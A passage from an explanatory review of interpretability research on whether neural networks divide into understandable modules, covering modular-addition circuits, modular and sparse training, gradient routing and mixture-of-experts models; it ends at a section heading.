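The original method is harder to apply to transformers. Filan points out there is no obvious way to turn an attention layer into a graph, and Satvik Golechha and colleagues later found that clusters in ordinarily trained layers were barely better than chance. Most work on language models has instead grouped neurons by when they are active or when they matter. These groups are relevant to functional specialisation and mechanism separability, but they are not evidence of weight modularity.

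*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that few neurons are active at once. In a version of Google's T5 model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons in the ordinary layers. The team put neurons that were often active together into groups of 32, called experts, and trained a small network to choose which experts to run on each input. The models kept over 95% of their performance while running only 10 to 30% of the parameters in these layers. This is encouraging for mechanism separability, because someone interpreting the model could ignore most of the groups on any one input. But the team chose the group size to balance speed against accuracy, so it does not correspond to any natural division in the model.

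An overlapping team then asked whether such experts have distinct functions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for the neurons whose activity best predicted the answers to 576 small problems, and checked whether these neurons were concentrated in certain experts. They also divided the same trained model into random groups for comparison:

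| Kind of problem | Share of experts with a concentration | Share of random groups with one |
|---|---|---|
| Telling word senses apart | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Recognising true facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Classifying text | 12.0% | 0.7% |

The experts do clearly better than random groups on facts and classification, but only slightly better on word senses, which supplied 529 of the 576 problems. When the team added noise to about 3% of all experts, chosen for their usefulness in classification, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. But accuracy also fell on classification tasks not used to choose the experts, which suggests that these experts are generally important rather than each specialized for a particular task.

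Trained networks also need to be compared with untrained ones. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) found task-specific clusters in a language model and an image model, but the pattern of which neurons matter persisted to some extent in randomly initialised models. Part of what looks like learned organisation may therefore come from the architecture or the data.

The large models that Han and colleagues studied are harder to dismiss in this way. Pairs of tasks from the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else, so the finer divisions seem to come with the ability to reason. Still, 12.9% is a small overlap for a supposed module,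 and knowing which neurons matter for physical reasoning does not explain how the model reasons about falling objects.

Labels can make such groups seem better understood than they are. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into a chosen number of modules and names each one from a language model's summaries of the texts that activate it most. One of the ten modules in one division is "Algorithmic Programming", which splits into narrower modules when the number is raised to twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. These names describe the subject of the texts, but the computation could vary a great deal between texts on the same subject.

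Researchers have learned more from smaller groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They linked neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions and used these links to sort them into groups. They then tested each group on new prompts in two ways. In one test they ablated the group, which should change the prediction. In the other they kept the group and attention intact and ablated nearly everything else in the same layers, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged.

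One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six usually changed the prediction drastically. The team also kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, and this largely preserved the prediction. The ten were these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because the others compensated. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered, so here the group is a better unit of explanation than the neuron.

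For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of this kind that passed their tests, compared with 3% for random groups. Passing means only that the group accounts for what at least one layer contributes to the prediction. When they required the group to do this for twelve of the model's 32 layers, coverage fell to 3.3%. Much of what the groups do is also simple. In a sample that a language model classified, 31.3% of the explained prompts involved common phrases such as "made up", and only 2.9% involved retrieval or computation.

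The true share could be higher, because the method assigns each neuron to only one group at each setting, although a neuron may serve several mechanisms, and it examines only the last position in the prompt. It also shows what a group does more readily than how the group does it. For example, one group of 42 neurons helps the model multiply, and without it the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. This locates part of the multiplication, but researchers still have to work out how the neurons perform it.

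## Has a network with spread-out computation ever been understood?

Researchers know much more about how one far smaller network does arithmetic than about how Llama does it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. No neuron stands for a particular number, and each sum uses neurons throughout the layer. If people have understood this network anyway, visible modules may not be a prerequisite.

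### Addition on a circle

The method resembles reading a clock. With a modulus of 5, the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72 degrees apart around a circle, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Adding those angles gives 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step, and combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry:

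cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 4, this comes to (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network uses these two values to calculate a score, cos(w(a + b − c)), for every possible answer c. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others.

If 113 numbers shared one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. With a modulus of 5, two circles are enough to push every wrong answer well below the right one:

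| Answer c | Score with 72° steps | Score with 144° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The trained network uses five step sizes, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 1/113 of a turn. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores across all five frequencies rules it out.

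Nanda and colleagues checked this account mainly by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The neurons pass on their results along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and removing those directions made the network do worse than guessing. Five waves of the predicted form explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

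The account also helped explain how the network learned. It memorised its examples early but began to answer new sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, the team could see the general method forming from about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on new sums improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

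### One frequency at a time

The computation is much less entangled than it looks. In 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those 433 neurons with simple formulas did not change accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%. The neurons also affect the output through the frequency they respond to. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through that frequency's sine and cosine. A reader can therefore explain each frequency separately and add up the results.

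So the example is evidence that understanding a network doesn't require visible modules, though it may still require separable parts. The frequency groups appear only when someone describes the network in terms of waves. A search for clusters in the weights would probably miss them, because they all read from the same 128 activations and all contribute to the same 113 scores. Researchers have also trained a modular-addition transformer to be fully clusterable, but nothing in this network's training encouraged clusters.

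The network falls short of mechanism separability in one respect. All five frequencies contribute to every sum, so a reader can never ignore most of them, whatever the input. This hardly matters with five frequencies, but it would matter a great deal in a model with a million mechanisms that all ran at once.

The neurons in a frequency group depend on one another. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, an average of about 47 neurons for each of the 11 possible frequencies. A single neuron gives a noisy, biased signal. The neurons in a group have nearly the same strength and differ mainly in phase, meaning where their wave starts. Their phases spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel in what the paper calls majority voting.

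*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sort of shared computation as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The paper addresses a gap in the 2023 account, which described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

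These groups are probably the best example so far of people understanding computation that they cannot usefully divide further. People can understand them because the units are so alike that one rule covers them all, as in the imaginary network where every unit receives the average. Nothing suggests that the neurons behind a language model's knowledge of, say, tax law are alike in this way.

### Rival accounts of the same sum

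In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the architecture led to what looked like a different algorithm from the clock. Their "pizza" networks take the point midway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding the angles. For 3 and 4 with a modulus of 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 252 degrees, and doubling this gives 504 degrees, the same as adding the angles.

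The method works poorly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The networks compensate by using several circles. One pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly when the team left it a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the transformers that had learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have used related methods, but the team left them largely unexplained. If tiny networks solve the same sum in unrelated ways, a large model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, which would make explanations harder to reuse.

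McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reconcile these accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that all these networks narrow down the answer in the same way. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly favours a set of candidates, though only approximately, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Single waves fitted the first-layer neurons well in networks with one to four layers, but later layers in transformers often mixed two kinds of wave. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network also relies on a few frequencies.

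McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a network that adds modulo a much larger number has only a few more parts to explain.

The clock may not exist in trained networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of networks and found that those thought to use the clock method and those thought to use the pizza method arrange their first-layer signals in nearly the same flat disc, as expected from the pizza method. The paper concludes that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". If the paper is right, the 2023 account was right about the frequencies and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers.

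The clock explanation passed its tests anyway, and Yip and colleagues' results suggest why. In a network built to use the pizza method, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the scores and the pizza formula only 86%. Most neurons carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which makes up for the pizza method's weak spots, making the output look like a clock's. A close match to the output therefore did not show which algorithm produced it. However, the revised explanations still divide the network by frequency, so the case for separable parts doesn't depend on whether the clock explanation is correct.

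### Measuring understanding by proof

An explanation can pass ablation tests and still be partly wrong, so a stricter test would help. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a model is accurate. The proof is a calculation on the weights that returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The calculation has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A good explanation should allow a short proof, meaning one that takes little computation, and a guarantee close to the model's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the proof's length as a measure of the explanation's simplicity, and the closeness of the guarantee as a measure of its accuracy.

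The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no layer of neurons, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives much more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. This takes about 140 trillion operations and no understanding of the model. A much shorter proof treats the model as three separate paths: one that determines where the model attends, one that copies, and one that bypasses attention. It also shows that success on certain simple inputs implies success on the rest. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that use the whole explanation take only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees 70.2%, and others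 guarantee less than 30%.

So most of the saving comes from dividing the model into parts, which gives some support to the argument from modularity. For proofs of the same length, the guarantees were also tighter in models that matched the simple description of attention more closely. The method therefore does seem to give better guarantees when the explanation is more faithful.

Noise limited the short proofs. The pattern of attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights, each of which is a simple pattern plus small deviations that nobody can explain. In the real model, these deviations mostly don't reinforce one another, but a proof that handles each table separately must assume that they line up in the worst possible way. As a rough illustration, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100, and multiplying tables can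 make the gap much larger. In this model, the worst case was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The authors suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

Modularity might not solve this problem. Even if a network divides perfectly into mechanisms, some of its weights may belong to none of them, and a guarantee has to cover those weights too. Yip and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their rectangles. The neurons' actual error was 3 to 5%, but the best upper limit they could prove with little computation was 48 to 70%.

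Formal guarantees for language models are at an earlier stage. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit on how far an interpretable replacement for part of one layer can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap grew so much in the later layers that they doubt the replacement supports any meaningful interpretation. Their tools can't yet handle a whole model at once.

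### From toy networks to large ones

The modular-addition network was an unusually favourable case. It does a single job and has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one. Mathematicians had also long known that waves are the natural way to describe addition on a circle. There is no comparable theory of how a model should continue a legal argument. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* still describes research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

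Even a small change of task can hide the structure. Earlier work reported that transformers that multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a transformer by writing each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base, so that multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 is 2⁵, which equals 2. Waves over the exponents suit multiplication just as waves over the numbers themselves suit addition.

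A network can therefore look entangled only because nobody has found the right coordinates. This gives some hope for understanding large models, but it also makes the claim that they must be separable hard to refute, because a failed search for parts could mean either that the computation is entangled or that the researchers used the wrong coordinates.

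## Does training a network to be modular make it easier to understand?

Researchers could avoid the search for the right coordinates by training networks whose parts are easy to find. This may be possible, because evolution produced many modules in animals and plants, such as organs, that nobody designed. Biologists have proposed several causes of this modularity, and ordinary training lacks the two that researchers have studied most.

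### Why evolved systems are modular

Part of a goal may change while the rest stays the same. For example, an animal's food supply can change while the terrain doesn't, and a separate digestive system can then adapt without disturbing the muscles. Kashtan and Alon (2005) simulated this by evolving networks to compute a logical function, repeatedly changing one part of the function and keeping the rest fixed. The networks became more modular, and their structure matched the parts of the function. But researchers who later tried to repeat the experiment tentatively concluded that the result does not replicate.

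Connections also use energy and space. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of object. Selecting for less wiring as well as performance made the networks more modular, and they performed better after a limited number of generations. But the best networks selected for performance alone beat the best ones selected for both, which may be why that kind of selection doesn't produce modules.

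Connection cost probably doesn't fully explain modularity. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing C. elegans nervous system* (2009) compares a worm's wiring with a network optimised for fast communication and short connections. The differences suggest that the worm's modules probably also help it process information. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), simulated evolution kept the modularity of successful networks within a narrow band and reduced connection cost within it, so reducing cost seems to have refined modular networks rather than created them.

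Ordinary training usually keeps one goal throughout, such as predicting the next word, and gives neurons no positions, so no connection is longer than another. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. This symmetry explains only why related neurons need not sit together, since weight modularity doesn't depend on the order of the neurons either. Ordinary training also gives a network no reason to avoid connections between neurons that do different jobs, and this is what allows it to be less modular.

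### Charging for long connections

Liu and colleagues supply such a reason by giving neurons positions. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, spaces out the neurons of each layer along a line and charges for every connection in proportion to its length d and its strength |w|:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

λ sets how strongly the penalty affects training. A similar penalty applies to biases. A connection of strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its length is 1 and 2 if its length is 4, so training weakens long connections unless they improve the predictions enough. If all connections had the same length, this would be L1 regularisation, a common penalty that removes weak connections regardless of which neurons they join.

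Small changes to the weights can't easily move a neuron's function to the other end of a layer, because the network would usually perform worse during the move. So every 200 steps, the method swaps the most strongly connected neurons with others in the same layer whenever this lowers the total penalty. Each neuron's weights move with it, so the network's outputs stay the same.

On small problems, the modules are visible in a drawing of the network. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas that used different inputs, it split into two parallel halves, one for each formula. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each module matters for most sums, and a reader could not ignore any of them even though the weights divided cleanly. The paper compares the way these modules work together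 to a majority vote.

Performance mostly fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about elevenfold from a very low level. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor, usually in minutes.

Liu and colleagues hoped that visible modules would also help other interpretability methods. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a small digit classifier. To find the circuit that detects circles, an automated search ran the network on a 3, copied in activations from an 8 one at a time, and kept the neurons that moved the output most towards that for an 8. A similar search with 4s and 9s looked for a circuit that detects straight lines. The table shows how far each circuit's output was from the full network's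 (lower is better) and how long the search took:

| Training | Gap for circles | Gap for lines | Search for circles | Search for lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s |

The results support a weaker claim than Nainani's conclusion that modular training significantly improves both the speed of the search and the quality of the circuits. The plain L1 penalty, which ignores distance, accounts for 86% of the improvement on circles and 99% on lines, so positions and swapping added little in this test. Swapping also needed almost one and a half times as much memory during training. The search became less than 3% faster. Networks with a penalty may also produce smaller scores in general, which would shrink the gap without making the circuit more faithful.

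### Modules in agents that learn by trial and error

A similar penalty produced modules with clearer functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained agents to move around small grids. In two tasks, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and in another it had to choose the correct key from two and go to it. The networks that chose the moves had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. As the team raised the penalty, the networks split into modules for different directions, such as one for left and right and another for up and down.

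To find the modules automatically, the team used a standard algorithm that groups strongly connected neurons, then merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised a combined score. One half of the score is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it. For example, a module with connection strength of 9 inside it and 1 crossing its border has an isolation of 0.9. The other half measures how well the groups match a second grouping of neurons by whether their activations rise and fall together.

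The team then changed the modules' parameters to see what each module did. In one network, setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it, cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In another, doing the same to a different module cut up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's parameters instead made the agent move the wrong way, and its up and down moves went from 37 successes per failure to 103 failures per success.

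This is good evidence that training can produce modules whose jobs a person can describe and test. But it was an easy case, because the inputs were positions along each axis and the outputs were moves along each axis. When modules appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Knowing that a module controls vertical movement also doesn't explain how its neurons weigh a nearby goal against a nearby obstacle.

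The most useful discovery came from a network with a single module. Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and saw from a drawing of its few remaining connections that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. That strategy works only if the opponent simply follows the ball. They retrained the agent without that input, and it played almost as well. The drawing was useful because few connections remained, not because the network was split into modules.

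### Rewarding separation directly

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, do without positions and reward the separation itself. They divide the neurons on both sides of a layer of weights into k clusters, and define clusterability as the share of the squared weight that stays inside clusters:

C = (Σ Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (Σ Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

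Squaring gives large weights more influence. If a layer has one weight of 3 inside a cluster and one weight of 1 between clusters, C is 9/10 = 0.9, while unsquared strengths would give 3/4 = 0.75. A higher C is better, unlike with the n-cut. A layer without structure scores about 1/k when divided into k equal clusters.

The team first measured an ordinary network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues had used, divided it into two clusters with a score of only 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. In other words, 40% of the squared weight ran between the clusters. They then trained networks with clusterability as part of the objective:

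total loss = prediction loss − λC

Since the order of neurons is arbitrary, at this stage they cut each layer into equal blocks rather than looking for natural clusters, and let training move the weights into the blocks. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, two further passes through the training data raised the score from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters, and from 0.24 to 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered. It represented numbers with much the same waves as the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, so it had probably learned the same algorithm but organized it into clusters.

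Training for modularity made circuits smaller. For each type of object in CIFAR-10, the team removed connections one at a time as long as the network could still recognise that type, then counted the remaining parameters. Circuits from the network trained without the added loss had on average 61.25% more parameters, so the modular circuits were roughly 38% smaller, which leaves much less for a researcher to interpret. But the added loss covered less than 2% of this network's connections, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a whole image classifier is modular.

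The first version of the paper claimed that the clusters also specialise. One of the image network's four clusters could recognise lorries by itself, and without it the network could not recognise them. The same was true of another cluster and deer. Establishing that training increased specialisation requires comparing these results with those from an ordinary network cut into the same blocks. The latest version reports smaller circuits but no increase in specialisation in either the image network or the language models, although the team had expected this to be the main benefit.

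The results for GPT-2 suggest why. The team took inputs that the model handled correctly, tested each of its four modules with the other three switched off, and counted how many failed. All four failed on about 30% of inputs in an ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. In the main text of the first version, the team concludes that most predictions need only one or two modules. According to an appendix, though, a count of one means that one module failed and each of the other three could handle the input alone, so those three were interchangeable on that input, which is nearly the opposite of being specialized.

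The added loss does not prevent all four clusters from doing the same job, because C reaches 1 in that case as well as when they do four different jobs.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler modules. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four separate clusters of 16 neurons have room for far fewer features than 64 neurons together. They present this as a smaller space for interpreters to search. Splitting the layer also reduces its capacity, which may not matter in a small image network but could matter a lot in a language model that relies on superposition.

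### Deciding what each part learns

Béna and Goodman found that their two modules specialised only when the links between them were extremely sparse. They suggest that designers might do better to create specialisation in other ways. One option is to decide in advance what each part of the network will learn.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) train a network to be modular by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. The whole network still processes every example, but a mask blocks weight changes outside the region the researchers chose for that kind of data.

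In their simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the pictures. During training, the digits 0 to 4 could change only how the network used the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only how it used the last 16. The team then trained a separate network to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for all the digits from 0 to 4. The split is cleaner than one might expect, because a code learned from only five of the digits normally works quite well for the other five too.

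The labels don't have to cover everything. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues reserved one number in the shared running totals for predictions of the word "California". Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became linked to the same number, although the team hadn't routed them there. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that once a region contains something useful for a topic, the network also uses it for related text, so there is less pressure for it to learn the same thing elsewhere.

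The rest of a network can still depend on the neurons where training has placed particular knowledge. In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 words about viruses and biology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on general educational text. The researchers wanted a larger increase on hazardous biology, and they got it only after briefly retraining the model on general text and then on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on general text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports similar trouble with a mask that confined repeated passages to certain neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed, and it became more sensitive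 to their removal as training continued.

A change to the training can reduce this dependence. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switch off the reserved region whenever the model trains on text that is clearly about other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other topics. After the removal, the model needed 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. In smaller models, less of the knowledge leaked out of the reserved region as model size grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026)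 uses a related procedure to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an already trained model.

Cloud and colleagues say their method produces a "partially-understandable internal structure", which seems right. People know which region of the network holds a topic, and can delete that region or monitor its activity, without knowing how it works. That may be enough for someone who only wants a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses. But the method applies only to topics that somebody thought of in advance, and the rest of the network is as hard to understand as any other network.

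### Letting the model choose its experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, training divides the work among groups of neurons called experts. Each layer contains many experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design because it saves computation, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes it as the most efficient way to scale up language models. As a side effect, it also gives researchers something like separable mechanisms, because the experts that the router doesn't pick for a token contribute nothing to the output for that token.

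According to *The Expert Strikes Back*, experts in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than ordinary layers do. The paper labels hundreds of experts automatically and finds that they often specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic operations rather than in broad fields such as medicine. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds a similar advantage in toy models with artificial data, where the experts organise around coherent features if their starting weights encourage it. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares two kinds of router in a model with 559 million parameters and 256 experts per layer. It finds that the experts specialise about equally well with either router, as long as the rest of the training recipe is the same.

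Other researchers have designed experts specifically for interpretability. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang et al., 2025) favours experts in which few neurons are active at once, and reports better predictions than GPT-2 and activations that are easier to interpret. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses 262,144 experts per layer, each meant to represent a single concept. It can have so many because the model's size grows only with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need about twice as many parameters. This requires the experts to share parameters, so they can't be separate groups of weights, though they may still be separate mechanisms.

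If a layer has only a few large experts, each does a lot of computation that a label such as "handles dates" doesn't explain. If it has 262,144, each may be simple, but about 34 billion pairs of them might work together. Attention, which is separate from the experts, also moves information between tokens, so even accurate labels for every expert would leave out part of the computation.

Most of these methods remain untested on large models. Soligo and colleagues' agents had 64 hidden neurons, and the largest model that Golechha and colleagues clustered, a version of Google's Gemma, has about a billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues' 700-million-parameter model is still larger than the one in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Expert mixtures are the exception, because developers already build them at full scale. However, they do so to save computation and don't choose the experts' jobs to make the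 model easier to understand.

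## Does removing most connections do what modules were meant to do?

Researchers who train for modularity discourage connections between groups of neurons. They could instead limit every neuron to a few connections and let training determine which ones. The resulting network is sparse, but it may not divide into groups.

Suppose each of 1,000 neurons has equally strong connections to three others, chosen at random, and someone looks for groups of 50 with few connections to the rest of the network. Short loops are rare in such a network, so even a well-chosen group looks much like a branching tree, with 49 connections joining its neurons. The 50 neurons have 150 connection ends in total. The internal connections account for 98 of these, and the other 52 lead out of the group, so about 35% of the group's connection strength goes to neurons outside it. If every neuron were connected equally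 to every other, the share would be 95%.

The sparse network therefore looks much more modular than the dense one, although nobody built any groups into it. *On the modularity of 3-regular random graphs and random graphs* (2020) proves the related result that sparse random graphs score above the trivial baseline on a standard measure of modularity. This is another reason to compare a network with shuffled versions of itself, which are equally sparse. The groups in the example are also poorly separated, because a signal from any neuron can reach most of the 1,000 neurons in about ten steps.

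Sparsity might still help the reader. This network has only 1,500 connections, compared with 24,690 interactions and interfaces in the modular network of the same size described earlier, and the number of connections grows in proportion to the size of the network. But for sparsity to help, each behaviour also has to depend on only a few of these connections. If every behaviour used all 1,500, the computation would be sparse but still entangled.

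Removing weights from a finished network does not seem to produce circuits that use fewer units or overlap less. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. The weights became more modular, with the gap between the network's n-cut and that of its shuffled versions rising from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% removal and to 1.03 at 90%. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then looked for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons and other internal units that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. The circuits took up 15.0% of the units in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the sparse ones, and they overlapped just as much. They contained far fewer weights, but only because weights had been removed throughout the network.

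The circuits did capture something real. In a version without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring the missing weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity if connections are limited from the start, whereas removing them later only thins out a computation that formed without that limit.

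### Holding weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed the limit during training. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights by magnitude in each weight table and set the rest to zero. If a table contained 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 and the limit was two, they would keep only 0.9 and −0.6. They began with all the weights and usually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

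A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the running totals that the layers share, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

To see whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. One is whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

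1. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one running total.
2. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input.
3. An automatic search adjusted the switches, leaving the weights alone, to reduce the task loss and the number of active nodes together.
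4. The team kept the smallest set of nodes with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its remaining nodes. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything outside it is frozen at its average. The search selects for circuits that pass this test, so passing is not very surprising. Necessity is a more independent test. When the team froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed.

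### How the model closes a string

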